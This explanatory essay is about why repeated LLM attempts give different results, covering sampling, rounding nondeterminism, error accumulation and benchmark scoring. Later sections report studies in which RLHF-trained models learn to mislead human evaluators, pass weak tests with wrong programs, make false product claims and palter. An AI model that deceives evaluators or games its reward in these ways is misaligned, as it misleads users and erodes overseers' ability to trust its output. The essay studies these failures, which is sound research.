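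The average hides these changes because gains and losses cancel. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. One agent, built on the small model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. If the tasks' outcomes are independent, the variance of the score in one run is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of tasks, where p is the chance of solving a given task in one attempt. A standard deviation of 1.5 points therefore implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11.

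If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). Two runs of this agent would therefore have different outcomes on about 110 of the 500 tasks. About half of those changes would be gains and half losses, so the totals would typically differ by only about the square root of 110, or ten tasks, which is two percentage points. On a test with four times as many tasks, the typical difference in score would be half as large, but the model would be no more reliable on any particular task, so four times as many results would change.

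Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent had a pass@5 of 52.9% (tasks solved in at least one of five runs) and a pass^5 of 15.5% (tasks solved in all five). On average, it would therefore solve about 37% of the tasks in some of the five runs but not in others. Another agent that scored two points higher on a single run might be better, or it might have had a slightly luckier run.

### Aptitude and unreliability

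A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do some tasks, or because it can still do them but succeeds less often. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, separated the two by running each task ten times and scoring each result from 0 to 100. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a task's scores, which is roughly the model's best performance, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When a simulated user revealed the instructions piece by piece instead of all at once, the average score of 15 models fell from about 90 to 65. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled.

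In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the effect of giving models questions over several turns depended on whether they could draw on retrieved documents. Without documents, their aptitude fell and their unreliability stayed about the same, whereas with documents their aptitude largely held but their unreliability rose sharply.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, simpler definitions are enough. Aptitude is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once, and unreliability is the share that it solves sometimes but not always. With three attempts, these are pass@3 and pass@3 minus pass^3. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used them in an October study of 90 failures in large online systems made up of many small services. The model had to find the component that caused each failure. It worked through one of two harnesses, either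 an agent that queried the system's records or OpenAI's current coding agent, Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name).

GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol were each run three times. Sol's aptitude was only 2 to 7 points higher, depending on the harness, but its unreliability was 7 or 8 points, compared with 32 to 36 for Luna. The share of failures diagnosed correctly in all three runs was therefore roughly 30 points higher for Sol. Luna could find most of the causes that Sol found, but not consistently. Its three runs with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a tester who ran it once could have reported any of those figures.

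Sol's higher average doesn't by itself explain the drop in unreliability. Sol was right 87% of the time with Codex. If it had had an 87% chance of being right on every case, about 34% of cases would have had mixed results over three attempts, more than four times Sol's actual share. With three attempts, unreliability is on average three times the between-attempts term in the identity given earlier, which implies that variation between attempts made up about half of the total for Luna and about a fifth for Sol.

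Changing the harness had a different effect from changing the model. Bi and colleagues also gave Luna all the evidence in a single prompt, with no chance to investigate further. In 26% of cases, it never found the cause, compared with 14% to 16% when it could investigate over many steps. Investigating let Luna find the cause at least once in more cases, but its unreliability was similar either way.

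A stronger model isn't always more consistent. In the audit tests, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same single-attempt pass rate at medium effort. Astra passed more tasks than Sol at least once but fewer on every attempt, so it had both higher aptitude and higher unreliability.

### Asking the same question in other words

People seldom ask a question twice in the same words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording affects models' answers, using factual questions and mathematics problems with known answers. A model wrote several new versions of each question, and automatic checks removed any that had changed the meaning. When people compared about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that the two versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of questions. The 13 models tested were older ones, from GPT-3.5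 to GPT-4.1 and from the Llama and Qwen families.

Rewording usually changed a model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both with the original wording and when the researchers took its majority result over all versions of each problem. Yet the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems. About 5% were correct only with the original wording, and about another 5% were correct only by the majority result, so the changes cancelled out in the overall score. The largest disagreement for any model and set of questions was about 23%.

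GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school arithmetic problems in their original wording, but for 15% of the problems, it answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to make use of this sensitivity by having models write their own rewordings of a factual question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers. But while GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. A user who couldn't check the answers would have been worse off, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

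The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, so that only the wording would vary. That setting doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable. When Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents with it, scores still differed from run to run by about as much as with ordinary random sampling. The remaining variation seems to be much smaller for a single question than for a long software task. When Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o complete instructions in one message, its unreliability was 17.8 points with ordinary sampling and 2.8 with the most-probable-token setting. Chance differences between runs could therefore account for some of the changed answers in the rewording study, but probably not most of them.

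## Why do two attempts at the same problem diverge?

Two attempts at the same prompt diverge at the first token that differs, and from then on the model is continuing two different texts. The token may differ because the software drew it at random, or because rounding errors changed which token ranked first. Most such differences don't affect the final answer, but a few determine which method the model tries.

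### Temperature

At each step, the model computes a score z for every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

When a model chooses between two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)), where T is the temperature set by the user or the provider. That probability is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The lower temperature makes the draws less random, but even at 0.5, two attempts would choose the same tokens across ten such steps less than 10% of the time.

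As the temperature T falls towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. "Temperature zero" therefore means always choosing that token, which is called greedy decoding.

Less randomness can make a model more accurate. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) compared temperatures of 1 and 0.25 on several small models. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.9% at temperature 1 to 62.3% at 0.25, probably because it drew fewer improbable tokens that spoiled a calculation. On graduate-level science questions, the same model scored 29.4% and 29.5%, so random draws weren't limiting its accuracy there.

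Greedy decoding (temperature zero) picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable text overall. Suppose a proof can open with token A (60%) or token B (40%), and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. The proof that opens with B has a probability of 40% and each proof that opens with A has 6%, yet greedy decoding opens with A.

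### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, it rounds down both times and the total stays at 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In the more precise 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

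The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The software divides long sums partly according to batch size, so other people's requests can affect the rounding in yours. In 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, identified this as the main reason answers differ at temperature zero. They sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. When they switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

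Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word and the text then diverged.

Yuan and colleagues ran each of four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model, more than 90% of answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 setups was only about one percentage point on that set, but nine points, or about three problems, on a set of 30 harder problems. Reasoning models have many chances to diverge because they write long answers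 and often reach points where the top choices for the next token are almost equally likely.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only the server load. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school arithmetic problems at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%), and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. On easy problems, then, most differences in wording don't affect the answer.

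### A few steps settle the route

To find out which differences matter, researchers stop a solution partway, keep the text so far and have the model finish it many times. The share of these continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the model's chance of success from that point. If the chance jumps or drops between one point and the next, the text in between mattered.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tracked how the most likely final answer changed token by token in responses from GPT-3.5, an early chat model. On one trivia question, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which it abruptly became Mia Sara, which was wrong. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were ones a reader would skip over, such as punctuation marks.

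Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran a larger experiment on 180 mathematics problems. Small Qwen3 models wrote ten solutions to each, and the researchers generated 50 continuations from every step (roughly a paragraph). They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the solution's final answer by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower when the model reasoned at length before answering.

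The wording of a step was a poor guide to its importance. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made an error, and checked its work each time. The first check had no effect on the chance of reaching the correct answer. During the second, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

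Attempts tend to diverge where the model is uncertain about how to continue. Zhou and colleagues restarted solutions 16 times from points where uncertainty about the next token had just risen sharply, and 16 times from points where it had barely risen or had fallen. The restarts gave about ten different final answers on average from the uncertain points and between seven and eight from the others. The gap is modest, partly because solutions restarted from the less uncertain points can still diverge later. Uncertainty can also be trivial. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that was uncertain between "company" and "company's", where either choice led to the same result.

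Uncertainty is useful for deciding which step to change. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) covers 125 problems that a model had failed with greedy decoding but could solve by taking a different step. When replacements were tried at early, uncertain steps first, the first acceptable solution appeared at an average position of just under four, compared with nearly seven when the order was random.

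A single early choice of method can account for most of the variation between attempts. Suppose a model picks method A in 30% of attempts and then succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise picks method B and succeeds 5% of the time. Its overall chance of success is p = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, and the variance between attempts, p(1 − p), is about 0.21. The choice of method contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.05)², or about 0.15, which is 72% of the total. A user who didn't notice the choice of method would see the model solve the problem about one time in three for no apparent reason. The 11 attempts that Naskręcki compared may have diverged in this way, since only one fully found the decisive symmetry.

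On many problems, however, the particular steps a model takes have little effect on whether it gets the right answer. Du and colleagues measured the share of solutions in which the right answer was more likely than not at every step. For the smallest model, this share rose from 24% to 61% when it reasoned at length. Larger models also had more of these solutions, and solutions that recovered partway through contributed little to their higher scores. More capable models therefore seem to do better mainly because getting the right answer depends on a lucky step in fewer problems.

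### Do errors add up step by step?

Long solutions give a model more chances to go wrong. If a solution has 60 steps and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At 98% per step, it is about 30%, so a drop of one percentage point in accuracy per step cuts the success rate almost in half.

This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Dropping either of the last two assumptions changes the result a lot. A model that makes a mistake in 2% of steps but corrects half of its mistakes succeeds 55% of the time instead of 30%. If half of all attempts contain no mistakes and each step in the other half has a 2% chance of one, the average accuracy per step is still 99%, but 65% of attempts succeed instead of 55%, because the mistakes are concentrated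 in fewer attempts.

Models do repair some mistakes, as the sign error in the geometry problem shows. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, generated continuations from successive points in solutions by 16 openly available models. In some correct solutions, which they call "detours", the right answer started as the most likely, lost its lead and regained it, which could not happen if every mistake were final. In other solutions, the right answer took the lead partway through and then lost it. Models with similar accuracy had different mixtures of these patterns, so a single success rate per step can't describe them all.

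Models also build on their mistakes. In an example from Bigelow and colleagues, a model is asked who the current British head of state is. If it writes that the year is 2021, it then names Queen Elizabeth, which follows correctly from the wrong date. Du and colleagues studied long reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In the smallest model they tested, the probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and mostly in a single jump in 24%. Some of the gradual cases may still stem from one early mistake, because a model that is no longer likely to reach the right answer can take many steps to arrive at a particular wrong one.

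In coding tests, failures don't look much like the result of many independent slips. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four coding agents attempt 50 software repairs five times each. Independent slips would make long attempts riskier than short ones, but the tasks on which an agent submitted a faulty repair every time tended to have shorter attempts. Mehta attributes this to agents misreading the problem early and going straight to a wrong repair. But differences between the agents account for part of the pattern. GPT-5 averaged about 10 steps and succeeded in 44% of attempts, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 53 steps and succeeded in 65%.

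The 60-step calculation is therefore a reasonable basis for caution about long tasks, but it is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. That depends on how many mistakes the model repairs and whether a mistake comes early enough to affect the rest of the work.

### Random and systematic error

A model that fails in a different way each time needs a different remedy from one that always makes the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by dividing a model's error on a task into bias and variance:

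error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick a particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model's errors are always the same and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

For a task with only two outcomes, the division is simple. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and the chance of success is p, the expected squared error is

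1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the last term is the variation between attempts from the identity given earlier. The imaginary model A, whose results never change, has an error-incoherence of 0. Model B, with its even chances, has one of 0.5. On the accounting tasks of Huang and colleagues, the published rates imply about 0.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 0.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so most of the error for both models was bias.

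When attempts are scored only as pass or fail, a model can make a different mistake each time and still have all of its error counted as bias. This happens, for example, if it overlooks a different item in every audit and so fails every time. Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their coding tests by recording which software tests each attempt passed.

The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. Models' errors were more inconsistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more inconsistent among attempts of above-average length than among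 shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

That comparison rules out differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A model may write more because it is already going back and forth between answers. Another result from the study supports this reading. Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the models had a larger reasoning budget.

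Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as inconsistent, though the trend there was noisy. Both bias and variance fell as models grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

Averaging a model's answers reduces only the random part of its error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of E. The variance fell to about 1/E of its original size, while the bias stayed the same. This method works for multiple-choice questions but can't be applied to proofs.

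Mehta's results point more towards systematic error. On most tasks, an agent succeeded in all five attempts or in none. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a repair every time but never fixed the problem, and these tasks accounted for 68% of its failed attempts. For Llama 4, the share was 80%. An agent's five faulty repairs to such a task were also similar to each other. On a scale where identical texts score 1, GPT-5's averaged 0.85, compared with 0.53 for repairs to unrelated problems.

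Mehta concludes that the agents misread the problem in the same way each time. The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because any two repairs to the same part of a program will have more in common than repairs to different programs. Five attempts are also too few to show that an agent can never solve a task. The agents also failed on the same tasks, which is better evidence. At least three of the four agents failed in this way on seven of the 50 tasks, and eight of the 50 were not solved by any agent in any attempt.

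The two studies are compatible. The first mainly shows that the random share of error grows as models work for longer, and the second shows that the systematic share can still be large. Trying again can help after a random error, but a model that has misread the question will probably make the same mistake again.

### What determinism would change

Providers could remove both sources of randomness. Routines whose results don't depend on batch size eliminate the rounding differences, as long as the model, hardware and settings stay the same. The random draws are also repeatable, because they come from a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Xin and colleagues used such routines with a fixed seed and had models write 512 solutions at a temperature of 1. When they repeated the run with different batches, every solution was identical to its original.

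The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has shrunk quickly. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that making one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable cut a server's total output by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the added delay per token to between 4% and 17% on their main test systems.

But repeatable answers were no more accurate. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% in an existing deterministic mode and 93.7% to 94.0% in normal operation, a difference well within the margin of error. Determinism ensures only that the model makes the same choice at each fork on every run, whether that choice is right or wrong.

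Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems. With a fixed seed, it will solve the same 30 or so on every attempt. In the identity from the first section, all the variation between attempts has become variation between problems, and the total is the same. Model B now looks like model A, but a different seed would give a different set of about 30, and so might a small change in wording, as the rewording tests of Faghih and colleagues suggest.

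If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, it would repeat any mistakes, and a user who asked again might take the agreement as confirmation. Measures of consistency also don't show whether answers are correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure on which an agent gets full marks if it always completes a task or if it always fails it.

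Determinism lets developers replay a failed attempt exactly, so they can change one instruction or step and know that any difference in the result came from that change. To find out how often the model succeeds, they still have to run it with many different seeds.

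## Why does a failed attempt read like a solution?

An attempt that misses the decisive step usually still has the form of a finished proof, with definitions, lemmas and a conclusion. Models learn that form from work that succeeded, and most tests give them no more credit for admitting failure than for submitting a bad proof.

### Learning from finished work

Mathematicians publish the proof that worked, not the failed attempts, and programmers release the version that runs. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a final answer doesn't record which approaches failed or why. In such texts, the common phrase "it remains to show" is nearly always followed by an argument and very rarely by an admission that the author couldn't find one. If a model trained to continue these texts reaches that phrase in a new problem and has no argument, the most probable continuation is still text that looks like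 an argument.

Form is also easier to learn than substance, and there is a statistical reason for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied "hallucinations", the usual term for plausible but false output. They compared writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. For a model fresh from the first stage of training, in which it only learns to predict text, they proved that

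error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. In the judging test, half the statements are valid and half are random false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and learning to predict text tends to keep it small.

A model asked for a birthday it has no information about can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. When judging whether a date is correct, it is therefore wrong about half the time, and the bound implies that nearly all the dates it writes will be wrong, though they will still look like dates. The bound is low for spelling and grammar errors, because the patterns recur everywhere and a model can learn to judge them almost perfectly. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in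 the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

A missing lemma, unlike a person's birthday, can be derived by a good enough mathematician. But the layout of a proof recurs from paper to paper, while the step that a research problem needs may not appear in any of them. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models are also more likely to fabricate information about rare concepts, and that they respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones.

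In First Proof's first batch, which preceded the June test, mathematicians saw flawed proofs that read like sound ones. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that models overstated published results they cited, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof remarked that a person who understood all the terms in such a proof would hardly make the same mistake. People usually learn a specialty's vocabulary together with its content, so fluent use of that vocabulary is much stronger evidence of understanding in a person than in a model.

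### When does guessing pay?

Later training could remove many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Whether a model learns to say "I don't know" depends partly on how developers score its answers.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If an answer has a probability p of being right, submitting it earns on average

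p − λ(1 − p)

points. That is more than zero when p > λ/(1 + λ). Under right-or-nothing marking, λ is 0 and any chance of success justifies an answer. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, λ is 1 and the threshold is one half. With λ = 3 it is three quarters, and with λ = 9 it is nine tenths.

Penalizing wrong answers makes a large difference to the expected score on hard problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems would average 5 points by answering them all if wrong answers scored zero, but −90 if each wrong answer lost a point (λ = 1).

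Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing fabrications. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores favour models that guess.

In a later Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

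They then gave four models from 2025 a simple way to abstain. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it found its two answers inconsistent. Each cell in the table gives the result without this check, followed by the result with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Average score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
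| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of each model's wrong answers. For all four models, a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would still reject the check, but one who used λ = 1 would adopt it.

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. Stating the rule helped somewhat. With a rule equivalent to λ = 1, GPT-5's score without the consistency check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with rules equivalent to λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at λ = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the submitted answers were right,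 although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

### Objections to the exam explanation

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that penalising wrong answers isn't a new idea. Kalai and colleagues largely agree, since examiners have long done it. Their new proposal is to state the penalty and build it into the main tests instead of a few specialised ones.

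A more serious gap in the argument is that the guessing rule describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but a public test doesn't train a model. It can influence a model only through developers' choices. The experiment shows which method a developer would prefer under each score, but it doesn't explain why past models turned out as they did. If guessing were only a response to the exam rules, announcing different rules should have stopped most of it. The negative scores suggest that these models either misjudged their chances or didn't adjust enough to the rules. The experiment didn't test training under such rules, which might have given a different result.

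The theory also covers wrong answers better than empty ones. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which excludes answers that contain only true sentences. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of error leaves out misunderstandings that depend on context missing from the prompt, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. Aletheia's answers about the wrong kind of "convolution" failed in this way. The guessing rule still applies to them, but only if the grader notices the substitution and marks it down.

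In its third batch of research mathematics problems, First Proof penalized bad proofs. Average scores on its chart range from above 0.6 to −0.6 or below, so a bad proof could lose roughly as much as a good one earned. Under such scoring, a system should submit a proof only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one (λ = 1), GPT-6 Astra's seven correct solutions out of ten would earn 4 points, and abstaining on the other three problems would have raised its score to 7. Humanize, which solved nothing, would have scored higher for correctness by submitting nothing.

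Siege left some problems unanswered, perhaps more because of its harness than its model. People designed the harness and could have built the scoring rule into it.

### When only the ending earns a reward

Training can reward the appearance of a solution more directly than a leaderboard does. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For problems with a numerical answer, developers can score an attempt by checking only the final number.

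Suppose 20 of 100 attempts reach the right number by valid reasoning, ten reach it by a lucky guess or an invalid shortcut, and 70 get it wrong. Training that checks only the final number reinforces all 30 correct attempts, including the ten with bad reasoning. A gap hidden behind the phrase "a standard argument" is not penalized if the final number is right. An attempt that ends with "I could not solve this" scores zero, the same as a wrong number. If someone later asks the model for a proof, the reasoning itself is what matters, and the model may still cover gaps in the same way.

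A similar problem arises when the reward depends on a weak test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small programming model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, though problems had 34 tests on average. They chose this reward to imitate people, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

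After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that human evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, a wrong program written before training passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests, and one written after training passed only 26.8%. The evaluators accepted the worse program because it passed all of their own tests. It was also harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs generally had more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

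### Rewards for human approval

Essays, reports and most proofs have no number to check, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward.

Wen and colleagues tested this method on reading questions. A small Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with two rewards, one learned from people's judgments on this kind of task and the other from general chatbot preferences. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

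Training raised the share of answers that the evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. The table shows the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, for questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
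| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before.

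The problem came mainly from the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by today's standards, and evaluators who had little time. These experiments show that training a model on human approval can teach it to seem right, but they don't establish how strong the effect is in current systems.

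False acceptance also changes the guessing rule. Write q for the chance that an answer is right and f for the false acceptance rate. If the checker accepts every right answer, the chance of acceptance is

q + (1 − q)f

and this takes the place of p. With λ = 1 and f = 65.1%, an answer with no chance of being right still earns 0.651 − 0.349, or about 0.3 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers therefore works only if the checker can recognise them. Automatic checkers have the same weakness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models acting as judges favour longer answers and often accept fluent falsehoods.

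### Measuring indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar failure in people. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, he contrasted the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, with the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indifference in models.

For each statement, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to its truth in a multiple-choice question, and whether the model asserted it (y = 1) or denied it (y = 0) when talking to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

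BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims follow the truth as closely as an honest speaker's. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86.

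Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants, and the researchers controlled what they could see about a feature the customer wanted. When the information was missing, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Bullshit Index, which measures how loosely a model's claims follow the probabilities it gives in multiple-choice questions, rose by about 0.29. Those probabilities changed less than the claims did, so the training seems to have altered what the models told customers more than the information they could draw on.

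The missing-information case most resembles an unsolved problem, because the model has nothing to support its answer. Another result concerns "paltering", which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After training, it was the tactic that led customers to the worst decisions, and its estimated harm nearly doubled. A correct proof of a special case, presented under a general heading, misleads in much the same way.

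These results extend those of Wen and colleagues to another task, but again with small models and a reward that deliberately favoured immediate satisfaction. A model acting as judge produced the counts of paltering and other tactics. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but individual raters barely agreed with one another, so the categories are imprecise.

Some critics object to calling a model's output bullshit because a model has no attitude to truth and so can't be indifferent to it. Liang and colleagues cite Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and define its bullshit by the intentions of its designers. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recommends the word but says chatbots "cannot care". *The Polite Liar* (2025) replies that the concept describes a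 way of producing statements, so a process that rewards them for sounding convincing, whether or not they are accurate, produces bullshit even without a bullshitter.

The index compares two outputs of the same model, so it can be measured without assuming that the model has beliefs. The "belief" is the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A high index therefore shows only that the model's answers in one format don't match its claims in another, and calling that mismatch indifference is an interpretation.

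The dispute matters less for technical work than it seems. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points to an alternative account by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, based on the content of an utterance instead of the intention behind it. A referee can likewise see that a proof lacks its decisive step without deciding what the model believes, if anything. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) argues that models with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit, and that the tendency to do so depends on how each model is made.

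### Training models to abstain

One such guardrail is training that makes abstention worthwhile. R-Tuning (2024) taught models to say "I don't know", and TruthRL (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage truthful answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) belongs to the same line of research. The simplest design uses the guessing rule as the reward, so wrong answers lose points and abstentions score zero.

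This can go wrong if a model learns to abstain before it learns to solve the problems. Let a be the chance that the model answers, and let G be the average reward when it does, so that the expected reward is aG. In a standard model of such a choice, the strength of the training signal is

a(1 − a)G

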